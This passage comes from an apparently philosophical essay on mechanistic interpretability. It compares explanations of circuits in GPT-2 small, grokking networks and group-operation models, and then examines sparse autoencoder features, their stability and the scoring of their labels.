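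This led first to three heads, the name movers, which attend to "Mary" from the end of the sentence and copy her name to the output. Four other heads keep the name movers from attending to "John". These four depend on heads that detect, at the second "John", that the name has occurred before. The detecting heads pass on partly the name itself but mostly the position of its first occurrence. Including some supporting heads, the complete circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

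To isolate the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the activation of every head outside it with that head's average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average keeps what those sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next, but loses the information about which name. The measurement therefore has a contrast class, so the circuit explains why the model chooses one of the two names over the other but not why it chooses a name over "the". The researchers also left the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each position separately, in place. The model cannot do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are removed, so the 26 heads are not enough by themselves.

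The 26-head circuit reproduced 87 per cent of the whole model's average lead for the right name, falling short by 0.46. A smaller circuit of thirteen heads did better on this test of behavioural faithfulness, coming within 0.1 of the whole model's lead. If a good explanation were simply a faithful one with few parts, the smaller circuit would be the better explanation.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless preferred the larger circuit because removing all three name movers cut the lead by only 5 per cent, as other heads took over the copying. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, along with two heads that lower the score of the right name. Neither group is needed for a rough account of how the model picks "Mary", but the model uses both, which is an ontic reason for preferring the circuit that includes them.

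Wang and colleagues tested the 26-head circuit for completeness by removing the same heads from the circuit and the model and comparing how each responded. The circuit passed when they removed random sets of heads or whole classes of heads, while the 13-head circuit did clearly worse. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found some that separated the 26-head circuit from the model by as much as 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original lead. The 13-head circuit did about as badly on this test. The 26-head circuit did pass a test of minimality. For each of its heads, they found a damaged version of the circuit in which removing that head changed the lead by at least 1 per cent of its original size.

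So the ranking of the two circuits depends on the test. A person who wants to predict which name the model will choose in ordinary sentences has reason to prefer the thirteen-head circuit. An engineer who relied on that circuit and removed the name movers to stop the model from copying names would find that the model still copied them. This resembles the ranking reversal that the interest-relative account predicts. A defender of the ontic account can reply that the engineer found a gap in the smaller circuit that existed regardless of her goal. That seems right, but it doesn't give the person making predictions a reason to accept thirteen more heads and a worse match.

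Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict that repeating both names would cause errors, since the model relies on detecting a repeated name. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses, the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. A control sentence that repeated the wrong name once more produced errors only 0.4 per cent of the time. They admit that somebody could have thought of this attack without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand why it works.

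Manageability mainly affected the choice of task. Wang and colleagues chose theirs partly because it "admits an interpretable algorithm", so their success shows little about behaviours that have no such short description. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses the same task because the model gets some sentences right and others wrong, and reports that GPT-2 small is right 79.7 per cent of the time. This is probably so much lower than Wang and colleagues' 99.3 per cent because the newer paper counts an answer as right only if the correct name beats every other token, not just the other name.

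### Addition as rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied the small transformer that learned sums on a clock. Their main network had one layer, four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it to add modulo 113 on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these pairs, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also began to answer the unseen pairs correctly, a delayed success that researchers call "grokking".

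The network adds by turning numbers into rotations. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, it places each number *n* on a circle at the angle *w*ₖ*n*, where *w*ₖ = 2π*k*/113. Counting up by 113 then makes exactly *k* full turns and ends where it started, so the network never has to subtract 113. It looks up the sine and cosine of the angles for the two inputs *a* and *b*, and combines them with the identity

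cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*)cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*)sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

and the matching identity for sines. The output layer then computes cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) for every candidate answer *c*. This is 1, the highest possible value, when *c* is the right answer.

One frequency would leave too little margin for error. For the inputs 50 and 90, the right answer is 27. At frequency 14, the candidate 27 scores 1, but the candidate 35 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, 27 scores 5 and 35 scores about 1.4, because a wrong answer that does well at one frequency does badly at others.

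Nanda and colleagues supported this account with several measurements. Five waves of the predicted form explain 95 per cent of the variance in the network's output scores. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple formula with one frequency explains more than 85 per cent of the variance in the neuron's activation. When they removed the ten directions that carry the five frequencies, the network did worse than random guessing. When they removed all frequencies except these five from the output, the network improved, and its loss fell by 70 per cent.

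This last result is good evidence that the network relies on the five frequencies. But a faithful explanation must match the network, and one that outperforms it differs from it somewhere. The discarded frequencies are part of what the network computes, even though they don't improve its performance. Nanda and colleagues could reasonably treat them as noise because they wanted to explain how the network gets its answers right, but that would not be reasonable for someone who wanted to explain its remaining errors.

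They also wanted to use the explanation to find out whether grokking is as sudden as it looks. They measured the loss at each stage of training with only the five frequencies kept, and again with only those five removed. From these measurements, they found that the rotation method developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, before the sudden improvement on unseen pairs, which came when training removed the memorised answers. A lookup table would have predicted the finished network's answers just as well, but nobody could have used it to follow the method's development.

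The modular-addition network gives little help in choosing between the accounts, because its explanation is close to the mechanism, useful for its purpose and short enough for anyone who knows some trigonometry to follow. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) extends the explanation to a model that answers such sums by generating images, and reports that this model also combines periodic features with trigonometric identities. Another extension, to operations other than addition, led to the dispute that Ayonrinde and Jaburi use to motivate their framework.

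### Two explanations of the same network

The additions on a 113-hour clock form a group, which is a set of reversible operations where doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing a single operation in the set. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form another group. In 2023 two teams trained the same kind of small network, with one hidden layer and no attention, to take two shuffles and name the single shuffle that has the same effect as both.

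Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the network multiplies matrices. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle *a* by a grid of numbers ρ(*a*), chosen so that multiplying the grids for two shuffles gives the grid for their combination. On this account, the network looks up ρ(*a*) and ρ(*b*), multiplies them to get ρ(*ab*), and gives each candidate answer *c* the score

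tr ρ(*abc*⁻¹)

where *c*⁻¹ undoes *c*, and tr is the sum of the numbers on the grid's diagonal. If *c* is the right answer, *abc*⁻¹ leaves every card where it was, and the grid for doing nothing has the largest diagonal sum. Rotations on a circle are a special case, since a small matrix can represent each rotation.

Their evidence was similar to that of the earlier study. The network they examined used two of the six non-trivial sets of matrices available for five cards. Scores calculated from these two sets explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the network's outputs, and the loss fell by 70 per cent when they replaced the outputs with these scores alone.

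Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the set-up and examined individual neurons. They noticed that the shuffles' contributions to a neuron took only a few distinct values. Each value corresponded to a coset, which in the simplest case is the set of all shuffles that move the card in one given place to another. They concluded that the network identifies the combined shuffle by testing which cosets it belongs to.

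One of their examples is a neuron that in effect tests whether a particular card ends up in first place. The first shuffle moves the card to one of the five places and contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on the place. The second shuffle brings a card to first place from one of the five places and contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. If the first shuffle moves the card to second place and the second shuffle moves it from there to first, the contributions are −2 and 2, which cancel, and the neuron does not fire. If the second shuffle instead keeps the first-place card where it is, the contributions are −2 and 4, and the neuron fires. The neuron also does not fire when the total is negative, so the network needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each card and place, are enough to identify any shuffle.

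Both teams had examined the weights and run interventions, so neither explanation looks like a guess. Stander and colleagues say it took extensive effort to understand why their interpretation of the same data differed so much from that of Chughtai and colleagues.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that both teams had overlooked. The network learns a small set of vectors that the matrices merely exchange for one another. For the main set of matrices for five cards, there are five such vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions. A shuffle *x* on the left of the combination contributes

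*b*ᵀρ(*x*)*a*

to a neuron, where *b* is one of the five vectors and *a* is a fixed vector (not, as before, a shuffle). Since the matrix ρ(*x*) only exchanges *b* for another of the five, the contribution can take at most five values. This accounts for what each team had seen. The contribution comes from a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues said, and it is constant on cosets, as Stander and colleagues said.

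To compare the three explanations, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each into a compact proof of the network's accuracy. Such a proof never overstates the accuracy, so a wrong explanation can only weaken the guarantee. The program based on their own explanation ran three times faster than checking every input, and it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they had trained on five cards. They could not get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone faster than by checking every input.

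The choice between the explanations depended mostly on further evidence. The new, unified explanation won because it described something in the weights that the others had missed. Simplicity would probably have favoured one of its rivals. "It multiplies the matrices" is a very short explanation for a reader who knows the mathematics, and the coset explanation can be illustrated with a pack of cards. A reader of the unified explanation has to understand both matrices and cosets.

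Interests affected the result through the choice of test. Wu and colleagues hold that someone who rigorously understands a mechanism should be able to guarantee something about its performance, but someone who wanted to edit the network might have preferred a different test. Their explanation made the proof faster and the guarantee stronger, so they didn't have to weigh one against the other. However, the guarantee fell below 95 per cent for 55 per cent of the networks, which could mean that the explanation doesn't fit them or only that the proof is too loose. Wu and colleagues were also comparing their own explanation with its rivals, and their failure to build a good proof from the older explanations is weaker evidence than a demonstration that no such proof exists.

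### Graphs that readers can follow

Since 2025, researchers have traced circuits in much larger models, usually one output at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method approximates the model's MLPs with a large dictionary of features, learned by a relative of the sparse autoencoder. For a given prompt, the graph shows how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the output. In one example, the model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph runs from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

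A complete graph is too large to read, so an algorithm removes the nodes and connections that contribute least to the output. This typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20 per cent. The researchers then group related features under one label by hand. Manageability plainly influences these choices, since the removed nodes are as real as the ones that stay, and a program reading the graph might not need them removed. The model doesn't determine how much explained behaviour to give up for each node removed. That rate has the same role as λ in Queloz and Beckmann's formula.

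Some of the computation is missing from the graph even before pruning. Whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct goes into error nodes, which keep the sums correct. A reader can see that an error node affected the answer, but not what it represents or, because it has no incoming connections, what caused it. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why the heads attended where they did. In the indirect-object task, this would leave out much of what Wang and colleagues set out to explain, since the important question is why the name movers attend to "Mary".

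The researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure measures their own satisfaction, so Salmon's warning applies. Interventions like the one with California are a better test because they show that a labelled group of features has the predicted effect, though they can't show that the graph includes everything that mattered.

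### Networks trained to have small circuits

Another approach is to change the network so that it has a shorter explanation. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with the vast majority of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron has only a few dozen connections, rather than the thousands in an ordinary network. For each of a set of simple tasks, the researchers pruned the model to the smallest circuit that could still do the task, and used the size of that circuit as their measure of interpretability.

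One task is to close quoted text in Python code with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit for this uses five channels of the residual stream, two neurons in the earliest layer, and one attention head near the end of the model, which uses one channel for matching and one for copying. One neuron detects quotation marks, and the other distinguishes single from double. The attention head finds the earlier mark and copies its type to the end of the text. The circuit still works when the researchers remove the rest of the model, and the model fails when they delete the circuit's few connections.

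That is a much stronger result than Wang and colleagues obtained, although the task is also simpler. Their 26 heads need the MLPs to work, and the model can partly replace heads that a researcher removes. A reader can follow every part of the quotation-mark circuit, and the parts are both sufficient and necessary. Defenders of manageability and of the ontic account can therefore accept the same explanation, because training has made the real mechanism small.

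In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but also makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve this tradeoff, but sparse models are inefficient to train and run. OpenAI says that its sparse models are much smaller than frontier models and that large parts of the sparse models' computation remain uninterpreted. For somewhat harder tasks, such as tracking a variable's type, the researchers have only partial explanations, though these still predict what the model does.

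Circuit size is also an imperfect measure of how easily a person can follow an explanation. Nicod's single axiom is small, but hardly anybody can reason with it. OpenAI's diagram of the quotation-mark circuit is easy to follow partly because its parts have recognisable jobs, which a count of connections does not measure. The explanation also applies to a model that OpenAI built to be explained. An auditor who asks why a commercial model refused a loan learns nothing from it unless researchers can extract such circuits from ordinary dense networks, which OpenAI proposes as one way forward.

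### The right level as a hypothesis

Wang and colleagues looked for explanations in attention heads, Nanda and colleagues in frequencies, Stander and colleagues in single neurons, and Anthropic in learned features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* argues that researchers too often assume that a behaviour is organised at whatever level their method gave a promising result. It proposes that they treat the choice of level as a hypothesis.

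The phenomenon and evidence from neighbouring levels both constrain this hypothesis. Researchers have to specify the phenomenon precisely enough to know what kind of organisation they are looking for. If a single neuron seems to perform the computation, they should check whether the computation survives elsewhere in the population, and if a pattern across many neurons seems to perform it, whether a few of them would be enough. The group-composition dispute fits this advice well. One team described sets of matrices, the other described the values of single neurons, and the explanation that reconciled them was an account of how the matrices produce the values.

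The asker's interests matter because somebody has to choose which phenomenon to explain. The evidence from neighbouring levels doesn't depend on the asker or on the reader's memory. A researcher guided by both the phenomenon and this evidence could arrive at a level that nobody finds easy to understand. The proposal is therefore closest to the subtler version of the ontic account, on which people choose the question and the network determines the answer.

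Its other principles concern how far an experiment supports a claim about a mechanism. Information that a researcher can read off a network's activations may have no effect on what the network does next. Even a successful ablation may not reveal what the ablated part does, because the rest of the network reacts to the damage. The comparison is with zebra finches, which stop singing when one brain region is suddenly silenced but recover after permanent damage to it. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits, so its effect exaggerates how much singing depends on that region. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the 5 per cent drop after the removal of the name movers greatly understates their normal contribution, because the backup heads compensate.

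The remaining principles concern how the parts depend on one another and what stays the same across networks. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks trained from different random starting points used the same general method but different sets of matrices. An explanation of one network in terms of its particular matrices would therefore be less stable across networks than an explanation of the method. Which explanation is better seems to depend on whether the asker wants to edit that network or to understand networks of its kind.

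### Whether circuits are mechanistic explanations

Philosophers disagree about whether any of this work explains networks the way biologists explain organisms. To explain a system mechanistically is to divide it into parts, describe what each part does and show how the parts together produce the behaviour. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that researchers can and should explain AI systems this way. Most other methods in explainable AI answer a particular person's question about a particular decision, and Kästner and Crook think that many such answers will never add up to an understanding of how the whole system works.

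Their main example is a circuit that detects curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier that researchers analyzed between 2018 and 2021. The circuit spans five layers and has about 50,000 parameters, but its discoverers could describe it in a few sentences. Simple edge detectors combine into detectors for lines and early curves, which combine into detectors for full curves. One of the discoverers then followed this description to set the weights of a new network by hand, and the network responded to images much as the original did. This is a demanding test of the description, because the rebuilt circuit should have behaved differently if the description had left out something important.

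Kästner and Crook also give interests a larger role than their enthusiasm for whole systems suggests. They adopt Humphreys's definition of opacity but count an element as relevant only if it matters to an agent's epistemic goals. A system can then be opaque to its developer and transparent enough for a user. They say that nobody can specify in general how much mechanistic understanding is enough, because people need it for such different things, and that a fairly abstract description is sometimes sufficient. Their case for the extra effort of mechanistic work is also practical, since it should allow people to predict failures that ordinary testing would miss. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, classified an apple as a phone when somebody stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Researchers could explain this once they found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and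 to its written name.

Stein takes the opposite view in *Does Mechanistic Interpretability Research Provide Mechanistic Explanations?*, a 2026 conference talk. Several philosophers have argued that some complex systems resist decomposition, meaning that they have no separate parts with separate jobs. Stein holds that empirical evidence suggests neural networks are such systems, and that central examples from mechanistic interpretability do not provide mechanistic explanations.

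Kästner and Crook anticipate the worry about decomposition. They reply that the parts of a network need not be neurons or layers and can be patterns spread over many neurons. They regard decomposability as a matter of degree, which researchers can discover only by trying. The circuits in this dispute do vary in how decomposable they are. The quotation-mark circuit separates cleanly into parts, and somebody has rebuilt the curve detector from its description. In the indirect-object circuit, heads change their contribution when others are missing, and the sets of heads that expose the circuit's incompleteness mix members of its seven classes, as one would expect if the division into classes were only partly right. But the quotation-mark circuit, the cleanest example, comes from a network that OpenAI trained to be decomposable, so it is weak evidence against Stein's claim about ordinary networks.

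Whether Stein is right matters more to some accounts of explanation than to others. If he is, a defender of the ontic account has to say that a circuit that assigns separate jobs to separate heads is not a good explanation of GPT-2 small, however neat it looks. On an interest-relative account, the circuit could still be a good explanation for someone who only needs to predict which name the model will write, much as the 1986 algorithm for estimating arm movements is useful despite its false assumptions.

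## Evidence from features

Whether a network has separate parts with separate jobs may depend on which parts researchers look for. In GPT-2 small, attention heads take over one another's work, and a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A division into features might be cleaner, and researchers usually look for features with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They also call the items in an SAE's dictionary "features", although the network may not use them.

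### What an SAE learns to do

An SAE takes an activation vector *a*, such as the 768 numbers in GPT-2 small's residual stream at one token position, and computes

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *a* + *b*_enc)

*â* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec

Here σ sets negative results to zero, and *b*_enc and *b*_dec are constants. Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one item in the dictionary.

Training minimises the average reconstruction error plus a penalty:

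‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ*S*(*z*)

The penalty *S*(*z*) is often the sum of the coefficients, and a higher λ gives it more weight. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the *k* largest coefficients. Many also include a small extra term that revives items that have stopped being active.

The researcher chooses λ or *k* and the number of items in the dictionary, and training then finds the directions. Neither term in the training objective measures what the network does next with its activations, or whether anybody can understand the items. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, explain that researchers use sparsity as a stand-in for interpretability because training cannot directly optimise people's ratings. The sparsity penalty therefore reflects a concern with manageability, but it rewards a short list even if nobody understands the items on it.

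The sparsity penalty can also favour the wrong items. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes as six directions of length 1, all at right angles. A dictionary of those six directions describes a blue square with two items, "blue" and "square", each with a coefficient of 1. A dictionary with one item of length 1 for each of the nine combinations needs only "blue square", with a coefficient of √2 ≈ 1.41. Both reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the penalty, which is λ times the sum of the coefficients, is 2λ for the first and 1.41λ for the second. Training will therefore favour the nine combinations if the researcher makes the dictionary large enough, even though the network encodes only six features.

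### The search for canonical units

The coloured shapes come from *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025), which calls a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and impossible to break down further. Some researchers had hoped that a large enough SAE would find such a set. One reason for doubt was feature splitting, in which a broad feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrow ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded text.

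Splitting would be harmless if larger dictionaries only added detail, as an account of ion channels adds detail to an account of a neuron. Leask and colleagues tested this by moving features between SAEs of different sizes, all trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. Of the 1,536 features in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE half the size. One of these was active on the phrase "make sure". Where it was active, the smaller SAE's reconstruction error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's was 0.29 higher. Adding such features to the smaller SAE generally improved its reconstructions, so its dictionary had been incomplete.

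The larger dictionaries had the opposite fault, because many of their features were compounds. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE, a "meta-SAE", to rebuild the directions of 49,152 features from only 2,304 parts. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given only the labels of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, picked the right feature out of five 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. However, the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so they may leave out some of what a feature such as Einstein's represents.

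A related fault is feature absorption, in which a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. For example, a feature for animals should be active whenever the text mentions a sparrow. But Ayonrinde and colleagues point out that an SAE can use one fewer active feature by having one feature for birds and another for all other animals. Someone who labelled the second feature "animals" would wrongly expect it to be active for birds.

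Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and that researchers should try several sizes to see which suits their task. This is close to the interest-relative account. The results also give some support to an idea that Williams and colleagues allow for, that a network can have rival decompositions with neither fitting neatly inside the other. But the results are about SAEs, so a defender of the ontic account can say that the network has one correct set of features and that SAEs are poor instruments for finding it. Leask and colleagues don't rule this out, since they say they are unsure whether canonical units exist. They also offer no rule for matching a size to a task, so a researcher who follows their advice can find out which dictionary works better but not why.

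### Features that change with the seed

Even with a fixed dictionary size and penalty, an SAE's features depend on its seed, which determines the random numbers that training starts from. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs that differed only in their seed. Each had 16,384 features and used 64 of them at a time to reconstruct activations from GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another SAE if one of that SAE's features pointed within about 45 degrees of it. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent.

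About half the features were stable and a tenth were unstable. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8 per cent were still unstable after ten billion tokens. The design of the SAE mattered more:

| How the SAE limits its active features | Average number active | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the coefficients | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
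| Keeps the 64 largest | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| Keeps the 80 largest | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The SAE with the most reproducible features also leaves the most variance unexplained. Reproducibility and accuracy don't always conflict, since the SAE with learned thresholds is as accurate as the one that keeps the 80 largest coefficients and has far fewer unstable features, although it needs more active features. But a researcher comparing the SAE that uses a penalty with the one that uses learned thresholds still has to decide how much reproducibility is worth, because the network doesn't determine that.

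The unstable features matter less to the network's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because unstable features are active less often, and removing the unstable ones still harmed the predictions less. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface details. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of their automatic labels, but in only 11 per cent of the labels for stable features.

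The unstable features are not random, which makes it hard for an ontic theorist to discard them as noise. Suppose some of a network's activations vary only within a plane. One SAE may describe the plane with directions pointing north and east, and another may describe the same plane with directions pointing north-east and north-west, so that no direction reappears. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial activations built from a hundred known features, twenty of which lay in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other eighty almost perfectly every time, but features in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the SAEs.

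The space that the unstable features occupy was also similar from seed to seed in GPT-2. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites this as a case where an explanation may be stable at a higher level even though its individual components change. This favors the ontic account, because the space does not depend on anybody's choice of directions. It is less helpful to a human reader, because the space has an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500, out of a possible 768, and nobody could label it. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not prove that every unstable feature in a real network arises in this way.

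### Choosing a dictionary by its description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed choosing the dictionary by description length instead of sparsity. Suppose somebody wants to send a network's activations to a friend, to within an agreed error. She sends the decoder once, as a codebook, and then sends the active features and their coefficients for each token. The best SAE, which they call an MDL-SAE (for "minimal description length"), is the one that makes the whole message shortest:

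total bits = bits for the codebook + bits for the coefficients of every token

If *L*₀ features out of *D* are active on a token, their coefficients take up at most about

*L*₀(*B* + log₂ *D*)

bits, where *B* is the number of bits for the size of each coefficient and log₂ *D* is the number needed to say which feature it belongs to. For an existing GPT-2 SAE with 65 active features out of 25,000, and 7 bits per coefficient, this comes to about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 activations directly would take 5,376 bits. At the other extreme, a dictionary could have a separate feature for every possible text of 128 tokens, so that only one is ever active. Ayonrinde and colleagues put the cost of this at 13,993 bits, but their own formula gives about 2,006. The ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, although it loses 7 per cent of the variance and the other two lose nothing.

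These figures leave out the codebook, but the coloured shapes example can show its effect. If each feature is either on or off, *B* is zero. Each direction in the codebook has 768 numbers of 7 bits each, or 5,376 bits in total.

| | Six features (colours and shapes) | Nine features (combinations) |
|---|---|---|
| Codebook | 32,256 bits | 48,384 bits |
| Description of one input | 2 × log₂ 6 ≈ 5.17 bits | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 bits |
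| Total for 1,000 inputs | about 37,400 bits | about 51,600 bits |
| Total for 100,000 inputs | about 549,000 bits | about 365,000 bits |

The larger dictionary saves 2 bits on every input but adds 16,128 bits to the codebook, so it shortens the total description only after 8,064 inputs. The better choice depends on how much data the explanation has to cover and on what the reader already knows, as with the rule and the lookup table for sums on a clock. If the friend knows that every input has exactly one colour and one shape, the sender needs only log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits each for colour and shape. The six-feature description then also takes 3.17 bits per input, so the larger dictionary never shortens the total.

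Ayonrinde and colleagues ignore the codebook in practice, because its length is fixed while the rest of the message grows with the data. A larger dictionary then adds only the extra bits needed to identify each active feature, one per feature each time the dictionary doubles in size.

Their method can still discourage needless splitting. Suppose that a tenth of texts mention salt and a tenth mention pepper. An SAE can have one feature for each, or three features: salt alone, pepper alone and both together. Three features always make the description sparser. But if the mentions are independent, an efficient code needs about 0.94 bits per text for two features and 0.95 for three, so splitting is slightly worse. If nine out of ten texts that mention one also mention the other, the three features need only 0.60 bits, so a feature for the pair is worth having.

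Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs that had the same reconstruction error. SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits, and those with very few learned almost whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned strokes that several digits share. A person would probably choose strokes too, although the selection used no human ratings. This is an encouraging sign that the shortest description may also be readable, but handwritten digits are a very simple case. The method also needs someone to set the tolerated error, which again raises Vaintrob's question of how precise an interpretation should be.

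### Whether features add up

A short code can be unreadable, so Ayonrinde and colleagues add a requirement called independent additivity. People should be able to understand each feature separately, and then several together by adding up what they know about each. This matters because 25,000 features form more than 312 million pairs, and nobody could remember how every pair interacts. An SAE's decoder meets the requirement for reconstruction because it only adds directions together. But the network's later layers may respond to two directions together in a way that nobody could predict from their response to each.

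Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this happens. For each prompt they took the sixteen most active features, removed various subsets of them from the activations and recorded how the model's behaviour changed. They then looked for the best prediction of the behaviour that gives each feature a fixed effect and adds the effects up. Their measure of failure is

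SAR₁ = (average squared error of the best additive prediction) / (variance of the behaviour)

Suppose there are only two features, and the model's score for the right answer is 0 with neither present, 1 with either one alone and 4 with both. The best additive prediction has an average squared error of 0.25, and the scores have a variance of 2.25, so SAR₁, the ratio of the two, is about 0.11. Adding up the features' separate effects therefore explains about 89 per cent of the variance but misses the extra increase when both are present.

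In real models, Ma and colleagues found that SAR₁ was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and behaviour they tested, though often only slightly. To test whether the SAE helped keep SAR₁ low, they compared its features with random rotations of the same directions, which span the same space and have the same sum. The SAE's features did better in all eighteen comparisons. For example, the typical SAR₁ for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B was 0.02 with the SAE's features and 0.12 with the rotated ones.

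This is evidence for the ontic account, because the advantage appears in the network's behaviour and doesn't depend on anyone interpreting the features. It doesn't show that one SAE's dictionary is the right one, since the dictionary was compared with random rotations, not other dictionaries. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee additivity either. In a comparison of six SAEs trained at the same place in one model, reconstruction error hardly predicted which prompts the additive account would fail on, while SAR₁ predicted them moderately well.

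How much a more detailed account helped depended on what the researchers were doing with the features. An additive account of sixteen features has seventeen numbers, one for each feature and a starting value. Including every pair adds 120 more. When Ma and colleagues removed features that were already active, the additive account ranked the resulting behaviours almost perfectly, with an average rank correlation of 0.978, and including pairs raised this only to 0.996. Pairs helped more with steering, which adds features' directions to the activations to change what the model does. For combinations of sixteen steering directions, on a benchmark of difficult exam questions, the additive account reached only 0.587, and including pairs raised this to 0.779.

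The account with pairs is more accurate for both tasks. But someone with limited time has reason to skip the 120 extra numbers when removing active features and to learn them when steering. Her choice depends on both her task and her capacity, and a program with room for all 137 numbers would not have to choose.

### How researchers score a label

An SAE can have millions of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use language models to label them. They usually give a language model some texts on which a feature is active and ask for a short description. A language model then uses only the description to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the feature's real activations.

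This is a kind of simulatability test with a machine as the reader, and it catches labels that are simply wrong. It is much worse at catching labels that fail only in rare cases. Suppose a feature is active on every word that starts with "coff". In a thousand test passages, fifty contain "coffee", two contain "coffin" and the rest contain no such word. The label "references to coffee" gives the right prediction for 998 passages and has a correlation of 0.98. The correct label would score 1, but few researchers would reject a label that scores 0.98.

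A high score also doesn't show that the network has learned anything. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and the labels could still score highly, probably because even a random network passes along some information about which token it received. A label such as "the word 'coffee'" can therefore be true of its activations. The stability test did identify the random network, because few of its SAE features reappeared from one seed to the next. Stability and label scores are useful together, although a stable feature can still have a bad label.

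The score also doesn't measure what a feature does to the output, because the procedure only checks which texts make the feature active. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) point out in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that in Anthropic's 2024 study of SAE features, how active a feature was was a much poorer guide to its effect on the output than an estimate of the effect itself.

### Coffee and coffins

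Ronge and colleagues examined published SAEs for Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. The SAEs have about 32,000 automatically labelled features for each of the model's 32 layers. The researchers considered a feature well labelled only if it was active when the concept in its label appeared in the text, and if changing the feature changed how that concept appeared in the output.

One of the features that passed, in layer 18, was labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" and was active on passages about coffee in English, German and Japanese. When the researchers amplified it, the model completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. When they suppressed it, the model stopped naming coffee as a Brazilian crop that Swedes have at breakfast.

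A feature in layer 29 had the label "references to coffee" but was active on the token "coff", including in "coffin". When researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, it normally went on to write "coffin". With the feature strongly suppressed, it wrote "casket" instead. The feature therefore helps the model write a string of letters, whatever the word means. An engineer who trusted the label and suppressed the feature to stop the model from discussing coffee would also have changed how it writes about funerals.

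Human limits do not explain this mistake, because "words containing 'coff'" is as short and easy to follow as "references to coffee". Manageability therefore gives no reason to prefer either label. The ontic account does, because only one of them describes what the feature responds to and what it does. The wrong label may be good enough for somebody who only wants to find passages about coffee, which counts in its favour on an interest-relative account, but the right label would serve her at least as well.

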